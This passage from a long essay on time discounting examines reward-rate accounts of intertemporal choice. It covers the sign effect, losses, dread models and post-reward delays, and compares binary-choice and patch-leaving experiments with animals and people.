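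A rough calculation explains an advantage of that size. Suppose the $5 takes two seconds to arrive and the three possible pairs of options are equally common. In three typical trials, the chooser collects $5 twice and chooses once between the one-cent penalty and the ten cents. If it pays the penalty, it earns $9.99 in five seconds, or about $2 a second. If it waits for the ten cents, it earns $10.10 in 104 seconds, or less than ten cents a second. Any penalty up to $9.51 would still give it a higher rate than waiting.

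The earlier simulation with four kinds of offer had no penalties. In it, the hyperbolic model earned 0.0465 units of reward per unit of time, and both exponential models earned 0.0490. The small difference is probably because a steep exponential curve can rank 0.0001 units after a delay of 2 above 0.1 units after a delay of 100. No value of k lets a hyperbola do this, so the hyperbolic model chooses long waits more often.

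This simulation is a weak test of discounting, because the rival models could not skip offers. A steep exponential chooser that could refuse any offer with a discounted value below 1 would accept only the 5 units after a delay of 2, which is the best policy in that environment. The hard part would be setting the threshold at 1 rather than 0.00001, because the chooser would need a rough estimate of what else it could gain in that time.

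The penalty was worth paying because choosers in the penalty task could not skip a trial, so the penalty worked as a fee for leaving it. If leaving had been free, a rate maximiser that knew about the $5 would have refused both the penalty and the ten cents. The prediction therefore applies only where refusing an offer involves a loss.

As evidence that people behave this way, Namboodiri and colleagues cite a 2012 brain-imaging experiment by Nils Kolling and colleagues. People could either engage with the current offer or pay to search for a better one, and they accepted small temporary costs to improve their chances of a larger gain. The experiment also linked activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, to the average value of the alternatives and the cost of searching. A person needs both quantities to decide whether a penalty is worth accepting. However,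 the participants were paying for better offers, not to escape a long wait for a small reward, and anyone who thinks one step ahead might do the same without assigning a value to time.

Direct evidence on penalties and delayed rewards is scarce. *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices* notes that few studies of intertemporal choice have included losses and even fewer have mixed losses with gains. It examines a choice between a small gain today and a small payment today that brings a larger gain later. This differs from the penalty task, where taking the small loss avoids the delayed reward instead of securing it.

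### How opportunity cost produces the sign effect

The TIMERR formula produces the sign effect, the steeper discounting of gains than of losses, if we simply put in a negative reward. Take the values used earlier for the magnitude effect: an estimated past reward rate (a_est) of 0.05, a look-back window of 100 and a delay of 50. With an opportunity cost of 2.5 units, a gain of 20 kept 0.58 of its value. For a loss of 20, the subjective value is

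(−20 − 2.5)/1.5 = −15

or 0.75 of the full amount. The opportunity cost makes a gain smaller and a loss bigger. Dividing by 1.5 shrinks both, and would leave 0.67 of each if there were no opportunity cost. An observer would conclude that the chooser was more impatient about gains, although it treats both in the same way.

The gap between the two fractions is

2 × a_est × t / [r × (1 + t/T_ime)]

where r is the size of the gain or loss. The gap should therefore shrink as the sums grow, and disappear if the chooser has been earning nothing. Sutlief and colleagues also derive the sign effect from reward-rate maximisation. In their version, reward earned outside the option causes it, so an animal that gets no food between trials should discount gains and losses equally.

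| Size of gain or loss | Fraction of gain remaining | Fraction of loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.17 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

### Small losses now, large losses later

The fractions in the right-hand column of the table fall as losses grow, so the chooser discounts large losses more steeply than small ones, the reverse of the magnitude effect. For a loss of 2 the fraction is above 1, so delay makes the loss worse. A chooser that cannot avoid such a loss should take it immediately.

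Taking a loss immediately gives the chooser a higher reward rate if the loss is smaller than a_est × T_ime, the total it earned during its look-back window, and waiting gives a higher rate if the loss is larger. Here that total is 5 units. If the chooser loses 2 units immediately, it keeps 3 units over 100 units of time, a rate of 0.03. If it waits 50 units of time first, the same 3 units cover 150 units of time, and the rate drops to 0.02. A loss of 20 leaves a deficit of 15 units, which is 0.15 per unit of time over 100 units but only 0.10 over 150, so waiting helps. With a loss of exactly 5, the rate is zero whenever the loss comes.

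As the delay grows, the subjective value of every loss approaches −5, so a loss of 2 seems larger and a loss of 1,000 seems smaller.

This assumes that the chooser earns nothing while the loss is pending, which fits an animal that must wait for a shock but not a person with a bill due in a year. In their preprint, Namboodiri and colleagues allow for this by letting the chooser expect to keep earning a fraction f of its usual rate during the wait. The opportunity cost then becomes (1 − f) × a_est × t. If f is 0.9, the gap between a gain and a loss of 20 falls from 0.17 to less than 0.02, and only losses smaller than 0.5 are better taken immediately. If f is 1, there is no sign effect.

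Namboodiri and colleagues accept that people answering questions about money almost certainly expect other income during the delay. For those questions, f should be close to 1. Yet most of the evidence for the sign effect, which they set out to explain, comes from such questions.

### What people do with losses

Researchers often ask people to choose between paying a small amount now and a larger amount later. Hardisty (2011), in *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, pointed out that earlier studies comparing small and large losses had used only choices like these. Someone who would rather pay $10 today than $10 in six months had no way to show it. He therefore added choices in which the later payment was the same or smaller.

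In his first experiment, half of the people facing a small loss preferred to pay $10 immediately rather than in six months. When the loss was $1,000, 22% did. On average, people were indifferent between paying $10 now and $9.70 in six months, and between paying $1,000 now and $1,070 in six months. The sample was only 50 people, and the difference in discount rates between small and large losses was not statistically significant.

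In a second experiment, 199 people imagined that the tax office had found an error in their back taxes, so that they would either receive or owe $10 or $10,000. They chose between settling immediately and settling for a different sum in a year. On average, they discounted the small gain at a rate of 0.51 a year and the large one at 0.29. For losses, the average rates were −0.06 for the small sum and 0.07 for the large one. *Good or Bad, We Want it Now* (Hardisty, Appelt and Weber, 2013), the published version of this work, reports the same pattern across three studies.

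The rate account predicts the direction of these results, including the preference for taking small losses at once, but it fits the amounts less well. The table converts the average discount rates from the second experiment into dollars. The rate formula has two adjustable quantities, the cost of a year's wait and the length of the look-back window. Fitting the formula to the answers about gains gives $3.24 for the first and about three years for the second. The formula then uses these values to predict the answers about losses.

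| Sum due now | Equivalent sum in a year | Rate formula |
|---|---|---|
| Receive $10 | $16.60 | $16.60 |
| Receive $10,000 | $13,364 | $13,364 |
| Pay $10 | $9.42 | $10.12 |
| Pay $10,000 | $10,725 | $13,358 |

The prediction is fairly close for the small loss but badly wrong for the large one, because an opportunity cost of about $3 makes no noticeable difference to a sum of $10,000. The formula implies that people should discount very large gains and losses equally, but these people did not. About $3 is also an implausible estimate of what anyone could earn in a year.

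Hardisty and his co-authors explain their results by a wish to settle matters immediately. People want a gain now because they are impatient, and they want to deal with a loss now so that it stops hanging over them. In their theory, this wish is equally strong whatever the size of the sum. They build on a study by Benhabib and colleagues, who estimated that having a gain immediately is worth about $4, whatever the amount or the delay. In the second tax experiment, participants typed their thoughts before choosing and later sorted them by topic. These thoughts suggested a wish to settle both gains and losses immediately.

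This explanation is arithmetically very similar to opportunity cost. Each subtracts a fixed amount from gains and adds it to losses, so each predicts that small losses are better taken early and that the sign effect fades for large sums. The failed prediction for the $10,000 loss therefore counts against both. However, opportunity cost should double when the wait doubles, while a wish to settle now should not. Fitting the rate formula to gains gives a fixed cost of $3.94 in the six-month experiment and $3.24 in the one-year experiment. The experiments used different people and scenarios, but the comparison does not support a cost that grows with delay.

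Results from other studies differ on how the size of a loss affects discounting. Two studies that Hardisty cites found almost no effect, possibly because their participants could not choose to pay early. *Discounting of Delayed and Probabilistic Losses of Different Amounts* found that people discounted larger delayed losses less steeply, as they do with gains. Leaving out the early-payment choices could hide Hardisty's pattern, but it would not by itself produce the opposite one. While these results conflict, the reversed magnitude effect is uncertain support for the rate account.

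### Loss aversion and changes to a due date

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, may also explain the sign effect. In *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, Scholten and Read give the example of someone who is indifferent between receiving $100 today and $150 in a year, but who would typically rather pay $100 today than $150 in a year. In their model, people weigh the difference in money against the difference in time. An extra $50 to pay matters more than an extra $50 to receive, while a year matters the same in both cases, so people will pay less interest to delay a payment than they demand for waiting to receive money.

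This explanation works for large sums as well as small ones, where opportunity cost fails. But it cannot explain why half of Hardisty's participants chose to pay $10 today instead of $10 in six months. The two payments differ only in timing, and in this model a later payment is always better. *The unified tradeoff model* (2024) acknowledges that some reported preferences over monetary losses contradict all earlier models of this type.

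Scholten and Read also describe a pattern that the rate account has trouble explaining. People demand more interest to postpone money they expected today than they will give up to bring forward money they expected in a year. Namboodiri and colleagues explain this by saying that a reward already received raises the estimated past reward rate, which makes waiting more costly. The pattern reverses with payments, where people offer little interest to postpone a bill due today and demand more for paying a future bill early. If someone treats a bill due today as already paid, the estimated past reward rate should fall. The rate formula then discounts the loss more steeply, so the person should offer more to postpone the bill, but people offer little.

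### Dread as a rival explanation

Waiting for something unpleasant can be unpleasant in itself. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, turn this into a formula. A chooser discounts the future exponentially at a rate λ, and a loss of size L also causes dread worth κL for each unit of time until it arrives. Adding up the discounted loss and the discounted dread, and dividing by L, gives

D(t) = e^(−λt) + (κ/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))

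For short delays, the chooser seems to discount the loss at a rate of λ − κ. If dread is mild (κ < λ), the loss still shrinks with delay, but more slowly than a gain would. If dread is strong (κ > λ), the loss grows with delay, and the chooser should take it at once. For example, if λ is 0.05 and the delay is 20, 0.37 of the loss remains without dread, and 0.68 remains when κ is 0.025. When κ is 0.075, the loss seems 1.32 times its actual size.

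The formula thus accounts for both the sign effect and the wish to get a loss over with, without requiring the chooser to give up any earnings. In support, Tannira and Bettencourt cite a brain-imaging experiment in which people whose neural responses rose more steeply as they waited for an electric shock chose a larger shock sooner over a smaller one later. Hardisty also concluded that people dislike anticipating a loss more than they enjoy anticipating a gain. He found that people discounted losses less than gains for health and air quality as well as money. Dread explains this more easily than lost income does.

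But in this formula dread is proportional to the loss, so people should discount losses of every size at the same rate. If we use the discount rates for gains in the tax experiment as λ, dread must be worth 21% of the loss a year to explain the answer about the $10,000 loss, and 59% to explain the answer about the $10 loss. Dread would have to include a fixed part, perhaps the nuisance of remembering an unpaid bill, to explain why people hurry to pay small sums. The rate account, by contrast, predicts the answer about the small loss nearly correctly but not the answer about the large one.

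### Testing the accounts where losses are the norm

The two explanations make opposite predictions when the chooser usually loses. The estimated past reward rate is then negative, and waiting is beneficial because it spares the chooser other losses. With a_est at −0.05 and the other values unchanged, a gain of 20 keeps 0.75 of its value after a delay of 50, and a loss of 20 keeps 0.58. The sign effect and the effects of size both reverse, and gains smaller than 5 units are better postponed. A loss of 20 that is more than 400 units of time away has a positive value, because the wait spares the chooser more than it will eventually lose.

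The dread account predicts no such reversal. Tannira and Bettencourt's formula has no term for what happens to the chooser outside the choice itself, so people should still discount losses more slowly than gains. If a run of losses made people more anxious, the ordinary sign effect would grow. Loss aversion gives no reason to expect a reversal either.

Namboodiri and colleagues derived the reversal in their preprint but cite no experiment that tested it. The reversal is not among the 19 predictions they list as having, in their view, experimental support. The experiments on losses they cite concern choosers whose surroundings are rewarding overall.

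A milder version of the test would halve what people earn between choices instead of putting them in punishing surroundings. The gap between gains and losses is proportional to the past reward rate, so this should halve the sign effect, while under the dread formula it should make no difference. The delays would have to be real and stop participants from earning. The experimenter would also need to know how far back people look when they estimate their reward rate, because someone who averages over a week of ordinary life will still have a positive past reward rate after an hour of losing money in a laboratory.

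## Delays that follow the reward

A pigeon that has just eaten usually has to wait before it can choose again. For a rate maximiser, a second of that wait matters as much as a second of waiting for the food, because each adds a second to the time between choices. Animals in experiments often act as though only the wait for the food mattered, and for a long time this was the main evidence against reward-rate accounts.

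### Counting only the wait for food

Behavioural ecologists, among them Melissa Bateson, Alex Kacelnik, David Stephens and D. Anderson, responded by proposing that animals maximise a short-term rate. On this account, an animal picks the option with the largest r/t, where r is the size of the reward and t is the delay before it, and ignores any delay that follows. In *Computerized intertemporal choice task in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with/without postreward delay*, Sato, Sakai and Hirata (2021) list starlings, blue jays and tamarins as species whose choices fit this rule best.

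In the repeated choice between 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds (SS) and 5 units after 8.5 seconds (LL), the rule always favours SS, even when an unrewarded six-second gap between choices makes LL the better option.

The ecological argument for the rule is that wild animals seldom face such a choice. An animal is usually already doing something, such as feeding in a patch of bushes, and has to decide whether to continue. Suppose each patch yields 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds, and another 2.5 units if the animal stays six seconds more. The next patch is six seconds away. If the animal leaves, its next food comes after 8.5 seconds, at a rate of 2.5/8.5 = 0.294. If it stays, the rate is 2.5/6 = 0.417, so the short-term rule favours staying. Staying, the equivalent of LL, also gives the higher global rate. If the next patch is only two seconds away, leaving yields 2.5/4.5 = 0.556, and both the short-term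 rule and the global rate favour leaving.

The rule works here because the journey comes before the next food, so the animal counts it. In a laboratory choice between two options, the same six seconds come after the food, so the animal doesn't count them. On this view, an animal that takes SS in the laboratory is using a good foraging rule in a setting where it doesn't work.

Like Ainslie's 1/t curve, though, the rule makes an immediate reward infinitely valuable. Namboodiri and colleagues point out that it implies an infinite k, while every discounting study has measured a finite one. (They say an infinite k means an infinite gap between trials, but k is 1 divided by the gap, so the gap would have to be zero.) Animals must therefore count some time besides the wait for food, or discount for another reason.

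### Why equal trial lengths make impatience ambiguous

If taking the smaller, sooner reward brings the next trial sooner, choosing it may maximise reward rate. To rule this out, experimenters usually add a longer post-reward delay after the smaller reward, so that a trial takes the same time whichever option the animal chooses. The larger, later reward then always gives the higher rate, and every choice of the smaller one looks like impatience.

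That conclusion depends on the animal knowing about the added delay. *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys* (Pearson, Hayden and Platt, 2010) describes the arrangement as unnatural, because a short wait before the reward always means a long one after it. The table shows how a rate maximiser might choose wrongly in an invented six-second trial. SS gives 2 units after one second, then a five-second wait. LL gives 3 units after four seconds, then a two-second wait.

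| Post-reward time that the animal counts | Rate with SS | Rate with LL | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.33 | 0.50 | LL |
| Half of it | 0.57 | 0.60 | LL |
| A quarter of it | 0.89 | 0.67 | SS |
| The average, 3.5 seconds, after either option | 0.44 | 0.40 | SS |
| None of it | 2.00 | 0.75 | SS |

An animal that uses the average knows how long trials last on average, but not that the longer delay follows SS. None of these animals values a reward less for being late. A hyperbolic discounter with a k above 0.2 per second would also take SS, so a single choice is not enough to distinguish a discounter from an animal that has miscounted the delays.

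The same doubt applies to Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment, in which pigeons chose between small and large meals in 60-second trials. If the birds followed the short-term rule, they should have switched to the large meal when the small one was four seconds away. A hyperbola with a k of 1 per second predicts a switch at three seconds. The birds switched when that delay was somewhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds, which is consistent with both predictions.

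### Showing monkeys the whole wait

Pearson and his co-authors tested whether two rhesus monkeys would become more patient if they could see the post-reward delay. Each option was a vertical bar with a coloured stripe across it. The colour showed the amount of juice, and the length of bar above the stripe showed the delay before the juice. When a monkey chose a bar by holding its gaze on it, the bar began to shrink from the top, and the juice came when the top reached the stripe. In the standard version, the screen then went blank for the rest of the trial. In the cued version, the bar continued below the stripe and went on shrinking until the post-reward delay was over.

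The monkeys' fitted k values were 0.48 and 0.22 per second in the standard version, so juice lost half its value in about two to five seconds. When the full bar was visible, k fell to 0.11. It was 0.04 in a third version, in which the monkeys also had to keep looking at the bar to make it shrink. A monkey that took all the time in a trial into account would have had a k of zero.

Cueing the delay had less effect on how much juice the monkeys earned. They got 89% and 92% of the available juice in the standard version, and 96% and 93% with the full bar. The two amounts offered were always adjacent on a five-step scale, so a wrong choice often lost them little juice.

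When Pearson and colleagues alternated cued and standard blocks of about 200 trials, the monkeys discounted equally steeply in both. Discounting dropped only once whole sessions used the full bar, and it rose again when the standard version returned. The monkeys could read the bars all along, since in control trials with equal rewards they told the post-reward delays apart more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the cue worked by changing what the monkeys learned about each option over many trials, and that seeing the information when they chose was not enough.

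### Three experiments on the post-reward delay

Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden followed this up in 2013 with three experiments that gave monkeys no visual cue to the post-reward delay, which the researchers called the buffer. In the standard task, the buffer and the delay before the juice always added up to six seconds, and the buffer averaged three seconds.

The first experiment compared this task with one in which the experimenters randomly shuffled the buffers between the two options. A monkey that knew which buffer followed which option should have noticed the difference. In the invented trial above, shuffling would put an average of 3.5 seconds after either reward, and a perfectly informed rate maximiser would switch from LL to SS. Namboodiri and colleagues reported no evidence in the monkeys' choices that they had linked the buffers to the options.

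In the second experiment, the monkeys received the same small amount of extra juice at the end of the buffer whichever option they chose. They then chose the larger reward more often. An animal with a fixed discount curve should not have changed its choices, because the extra juice arrived six seconds after either choice and so added the same value to both. The result makes more sense if the juice helped the monkeys learn how long the buffer was.

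The third experiment used the same buffer after both options, set at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds. SS trials were now shorter than LL trials, so choosing SS sometimes gave the higher reward rate. For the two rewards in the table, a rate maximiser should take SS if the buffer is under five seconds and LL if it is longer. The monkeys discounted less steeply when the buffer was longer, as the rate account predicts, so k depended on the buffer as well as on the monkey.

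To estimate how much of the buffer the monkeys counted, Blanchard and colleagues assumed that they chose the option with the largest

r/(D + w)

where D is the delay before the juice and w is the number of seconds the monkey adds for the time afterwards. If w equals the real post-reward time, this heuristic model maximises the long-term rate, and if w is zero it becomes the short-term rule. The best-fitting w was greater than zero but smaller than the real buffer, both in the standard task and when the buffer was constant.

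Blanchard and colleagues concluded that monkeys try to maximise their long-term reward rate but underestimate the post-reward delay. The fit alone cannot establish this. The model is Mazur's hyperbola with k = 1/w, so a monkey that timed the buffer perfectly but disliked waiting would also produce a low w. The stronger evidence is that discounting changed with the buffer and that shuffling the buffers made little difference.

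### Lengthening the time between trials

A constant buffer affects reward rate in the same way as a longer interval between trials. Earlier experiments that varied this interval should therefore have produced the same result, but their findings are less clear. Namboodiri and colleagues report that none of the earlier studies they cite found as strong a dependence, and that the effects did not match those expected from maximising the long-term rate. The studies that Sutlief and colleagues cite did find steeper discounting with shorter intervals.

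Sato and colleagues review related work and conclude that animals generally have trouble using any delay except the one before the food, though they note that Smethells and Reilly reported an exception in 2015. Pigeons and rats do respond to post-reward delays in some experiments, but much less than to the amount of food or the wait for it, so most of the disagreement is about the size of the effect.

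Underestimating the time between trials by a constant proportion would not explain why lengthening it had a weak effect. Suppose an animal counts a quarter of that time. If the time rises from 10 to 40 seconds, w rises from 2.5 to 10 seconds and k falls from 0.4 to 0.1 per second. A perfect timer's k would also fall to a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.025. Longer intervals would have little effect only if the animal counted a smaller share of them than of shorter ones, or counted roughly the same number of seconds whatever the interval.

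Animals may account for the post-reward delay better when deciding whether to stay or leave. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, rats left a foraging patch earlier when a 12-second delay followed each reward than when the delay was 3 seconds. Sutlief and colleagues have proposed a broader malapportionment hypothesis, in which animals underweight all the time they spend outside an option, not just the post-reward delay.

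### Four chimpanzees

Sato and his colleagues tested four chimpanzees with and without post-reward delays. The chimpanzees chose between arrays of red squares on a touchscreen, where the number of squares showed how many food pellets an option gave. In the training trials, both options gave five pellets and a post-reward delay made the trials equal in length, so the reward rate was the same for either choice. By the end of training, each chimpanzee chose the earlier food in at least 80% of trials. This preference could arise because the chimpanzees ignored the post-reward delay or because they slightly liked getting food early.

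In the main task, the chimpanzees chose between three pellets after 1 to 10 seconds and five after 1 to 30 seconds, again in trials of equal length. They took the five pellets 94% of the time. The experimenters then removed the post-reward delay and set the wait for five pellets at 20 to 30 seconds. With 1.5 seconds between trials, three pellets after an average wait of 5.5 seconds yield 0.43 pellets a second, and five after an average of 25 seconds yield 0.19. A rate maximiser should therefore have switched to the smaller reward.

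| Chimpanzee | Chose five pellets with equal trial lengths | Chose five pellets with no post-reward delay |
|---|---|---|
| Natsuki | 83.9% | 11.3% |
| Mizuki | 90.0% | 67.7% |
| Iroha | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Hatsuka | 95.3% | 95.6% |

The first column covers only trials in which the five pellets were 20 to 30 seconds away, so the waits for food were similar in both tasks. The short-term rule predicts a preference for three pellets in both columns, but in the first column it fails badly for all the chimpanzees. Natsuki and Mizuki changed their choices in the direction that a long-term rate maximiser should. Hatsuka and Iroha may simply have chosen the larger number of pellets, which left them with less than half of what they could have earned.

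All four animals did the tasks in the same order, and the group showed no clear difference between the tasks. Still, two of the animals were too patient, which mistakes about post-reward delays cannot explain. Rosati and colleagues had also found, in 2007, that chimpanzees waited longer for food than a model of long-term rate maximisation predicted. People seem to take post-reward delays into account more readily. In 2012, Genty and colleagues found that human participants chose the larger, later reward more often when post-reward delays equalised trial length than when the interval between trials was fixed.

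### Learning which delay follows which choice

Kacelnik and Bateson suggested in 1996 that animals don't count post-reward delays because they never connect them with the choice that led to them. When a reward arrives, the animal can learn to associate the cue with both the reward and the wait before it. Nothing comparable happens when the post-reward delay ends, so the animal does not learn that the delay follows from the cue. In the wild this would do little harm, since long compulsory waits seldom follow a meal.

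This explains why shuffling the buffers made no difference, and why a little juice at the end of the buffer did. It also fits the slow effect of the shrinking bar. A longer constant buffer can still make monkeys more patient, even if they cannot learn about post-reward delays. Because the buffer is the same after both options, a monkey doesn't need to know which choice led to it. It only needs some sense of how quickly juice has been coming.

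In TIMERR, post-reward delays can affect choice through the estimate of past reward rate (a_est). Namboodiri and colleagues assume that animals store only the wait before each reward, but note that longer post-reward delays still lower the past reward rate. This reduces the opportunity cost of waiting.

This indirect effect could also make an animal appear to underestimate the buffer. A TIMERR animal with a 20-second look-back window, choosing between the two rewards from the table, values LL above SS only when a_est is below 0.25 units a second. Its a_est falls to that rate when the buffer is seven seconds long if it has been taking SS, or eight seconds if it has been taking LL. A perfect rate maximiser would switch to LL at five seconds. An observer fitting the heuristic model would therefore conclude that the animal had counted only five of those seven or eight seconds, although it had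 not misjudged any interval.

### A biased clock or a lack of attention

Blanchard and colleagues instead attributed the low w to biased timing, meaning that the monkey perceives the buffer as shorter than it is. Namboodiri and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because humans and other animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes far more accurately than the fitted values imply.

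The shuffling experiment is also hard to explain with a biased clock. A monkey that counts a quarter of every buffer still counts more time after SS than after LL in the standard task. In the invented trial, it rates SS 1.33 times as highly as LL. Shuffling the buffers raises this ratio to 1.73, so the monkey should choose SS more often. Blanchard and colleagues did not find this change, although a small one would be hard to detect.

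Mikhael and colleagues offer a reason why timing might go wrong only after the reward. In their theory, called rational inattention, animals make the effort to be precise only when it pays, and the best precision is

λ* = max(0, 2R/κ − λ_0)

where R is how much reward is at stake, κ is the cost of acquiring information, and λ_0 is the precision of what the animal already expects. If R is too small, the animal makes no effort and relies on its expectations. Before the reward, the outcome is at least partly under the animal's control, so attention is worthwhile. Afterwards the animal can do little except wait, and it attends less.

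Poor precision alone would pull the animal's estimate towards the average interval, which would make short buffers seem longer. To predict an underestimate, the theory must also assume that an animal's timing is more precise when its internal clock runs faster. Poor precision would then come with a slow clock, which counts fewer seconds during the buffer.

Some evidence supports this link between control and clock speed. Bizo and White trained pigeons in 50-second trials, in which pecking the left key was rewarded during the first half and pecking the right key during the second. The time at which a bird switched from left to right showed how fast its clock was running. The birds' clocks slowed when the experimenters gave more food that did not depend on timing, and sped up when more of the food depended on good timing.

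It is less clear that the monkeys had more control before the juice than after it. Once a monkey had chosen, the juice usually came by itself, so the monkey only had to wait in both periods. Knowing about the buffer would also have helped it choose better on later trials, which should be a reason to attend to it. That reason was weak in Pearson and colleagues' task, because the monkeys already earned about nine-tenths of the available juice without knowing about the buffer.

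Mikhael and colleagues propose a test that uses light to stimulate dopamine neurons. In their theory, more dopamine speeds up the animal's internal clock. When trials are of equal length, stimulation during the post-reward delay should make animals more patient, because SS has the longer post-reward delay and the faster clock therefore adds more counted seconds to SS than to LL. In the invented trial, an animal would choose SS if its clock ran at a quarter of its normal speed after the reward, but LL if it ran at half speed. Stimulation before the reward should have the opposite effect. In 2021, they described the prediction as untested.

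A positive result could have another explanation, because animals will work for stimulation of their dopamine neurons. A pulse near the end of the delay might act like the extra juice in Blanchard and colleagues' second experiment, teaching the animal how long the delay was without changing its internal clock. To distinguish a faster clock from this kind of learning, an experimenter could stimulate the neurons for the first time after training and look at the next few choices. A faster clock could affect those choices only if the animal updated its estimates within a trial or two. If the pulse acted like juice, the change should be slower, like the one that followed when the monkeys first saw the whole bar.

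## Choosing between two offers, and taking or leaving one

A rate maximiser should be equally good at choosing between two offers and at accepting or rejecting a single one, since both decisions serve the same goal. Animals seem to be much better at the second. They often come close to the highest possible reward rate when they take or leave one offer, but they choose the smaller, sooner reward (SS) too often when a larger, later one (LL) is also available. If impatience alone were the cause, animals should do badly at both decisions. Several researchers have therefore given animals the same trade-off in both forms.

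### The same trade-off in two forms

Stephens and Anderson made the first such comparison in 2001, with blue jays. In the standard form, the birds chose between two food pellets after 5 or 50 seconds and four pellets after 60 or 90 seconds. The next trial began 30, 60 or 90 seconds after the food. In the other form, a bird first received two pellets at a feeding site, or "patch", after the short delay. It could then leave, or stay for the rest of the long delay and get two more. Leaving had the same consequences as choosing SS, and staying the same as choosing LL.

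The jays chose the larger reward more often in the patch version and shifted towards it more readily as the gap between trials grew, according to *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts* (Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie, 2024).

The short-term rule, which counts only the wait for the next food, could explain this. With delays of 5 and 60 seconds, it favours SS in the standard version, however long the gap between trials. In the patch version, a bird that leaves must wait through the gap before it next eats, so the rule includes the gap and gives the best long-term choice.

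In *Choice and context*, Stephens and McLinn (2003) tested this explanation by reversing the order of the meals. The jays received the four pellets first. They could then stay for two more after a shorter wait, or leave and get another four after 60 seconds. The options at the moment of choice matched those in the standard task, so the short-term rule predicted the same choices in both. The jays still chose the larger meal much more often in the patch task than in the standard task, which counts against a single short-term rule.

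Staying was sometimes the better choice, though. If the small meal takes less than 30 seconds, it yields more than the 4/60 of a pellet per second available elsewhere, so a rate maximiser should stay for it, and a jay that left was being too patient.

Carter and colleagues reported in 2015 that people also preferred the larger reward more strongly in a patch version of the task. Carter and Redish reported in 2016 that rats tolerated longer delays for the larger reward in a patch version. But Seinstra and colleagues found no difference between the two versions in people.

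Gomes-Ng and colleagues gave six pigeons the standard task and both kinds of patch. A small meal came after 5, 30 or 55 seconds, and a meal twice as large came after 60, with 40 seconds between trials. The birds preferred the small meal in the standard task. In the patches they preferred to stay, whether staying brought the larger meal or the smaller one. They still preferred to stay when staying took more effort, and when the delays to both meals were equal. This may be because the "stay" key led to a colour that signalled food, while the "leave" key led to a colour that never did.

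These pigeons would have seemed patient if the researchers had used only the first kind of patch. Other species may have the opposite bias. Blue jays store food in many places, so they may be inclined to move on, which would have looked like self-control in Stephens and McLinn's experiment.

### Four monkeys in both tasks

In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) found that four rhesus monkeys were patient in a patch task. A tendency to stay cannot explain this patience, because staying was the impatient option. Each time a monkey stayed, it got juice after 0.6 seconds. The first reward was 333 microlitres, and each later one was about 22 microlitres smaller. If the monkey left, it got no juice for 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, but the reward returned to its full size.

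If we ignore reaction times, a monkey would earn juice fastest by leaving after about eight rewards when the journey took 4.8 seconds, and after about ten when it took 12.8 seconds. A monkey that discounted delayed juice steeply should stay longer, because leaving delays the next reward.

In the same sessions, the monkeys chose between SS and LL rewards with delays of up to six seconds. The trials were equal in length, so LL always gave the higher reward rate. The monkeys' fitted k values ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so juice lost half its value after a delay of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

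Blanchard and Hayden used these values to predict when each monkey would leave a patch. All four left much earlier than predicted. Foraging theory's predictions were closer, although its equations have no parameters to fit and use only the measured juice amounts and times. After Blanchard and Hayden removed extreme cases, in which a monkey had probably left a full patch by accident, three monkeys stayed slightly longer than was optimal and the fourth did not differ detectably from the optimum. A monkey's k on a given day also did not predict how long it would stay in patches that day.

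If k measured a monkey's general patience, it should have carried over from one task to the other. Under the rate account, k depends on the setting, so it need not carry over. But the account does not explain why k was so high when trials were equal in length, since a rate maximiser's k would then have been zero. Blanchard and Hayden attribute the high values to the post-reward delay, which the monkeys had to learn about from a blank screen.

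The close match with foraging theory is weaker evidence than it appears. Blanchard and Hayden scored the match by how much reward rate the monkeys lost, and the rate changes little around the best leaving time. With the shortest journey, a monkey that took 12 rewards instead of eight would lose only about 8% of its reward rate. Their score for the discounting model is the difference in value between staying and leaving, so the two scores are hard to compare. The monkeys' early departures are still evidence against the discounting model.

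### Rats that were impatient in both tasks

Gary Kane and colleagues found more agreement between the tasks in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*. Their rats pressed a lever for sugar water, and each press gave less than the one before. A rat could poke its nose into a hole at the back of the chamber to start a delay, and then get a fresh supply from another lever.

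The first group of eight rats adjusted in the directions foraging theory predicts. They took about 1.9 more rewards from each patch when the journey lasted 30 seconds instead of 10, and about 2.6 fewer when the supply shrank twice as fast. But they stayed too long, which foraging researchers call overharvesting. Across three experiments, they took 2.0 to 4.4 too many rewards on average.

In one of these experiments, Kane and colleagues doubled the rewards and the delays together. This left every reward rate unchanged, so a rate maximiser should have behaved as before, but the rats took 1.9 more rewards from each patch. In another experiment, each reward took 15 seconds in total, but in one condition three of those seconds came before the sugar water instead of after it. This didn't change the reward rate either, yet the rats left 2.3 rewards earlier.

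The second result could mean that rats ignore the time after a reward. To test this, Kane and colleagues gave eight other rats a post-reward delay of either 3 or 12 seconds, and let the longer delay lengthen the trial. Staying took more time with the longer delay, while the journey still took 10 seconds, so a rate maximiser should leave sooner. The rats took 1.4 fewer rewards with the longer delay. They overharvested by about the same amount in both conditions. If they had underestimated the post-reward delay, they should have overharvested more when it was long.

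The same eight rats then chose between 40 microlitres after one second and 40, 80 or 120 microlitres after one to six seconds. In one version, a longer wait for the reward made the trial longer. In the other, a shorter post-reward delay kept trial length constant, so a rate maximiser should have ignored the wait. The rats chose LL less often as the wait grew in both versions, but the effect was more than a third weaker when trial length was constant. If the rats had taken no account of the time after the reward, the wait would have had the same effect in both versions.

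Of the models that Kane and colleagues compared, quasi-hyperbolic discounting fitted both tasks best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It combines two exponential curves:

D(t) = ω e^(−βt) + (1 − ω) e^(−δt)

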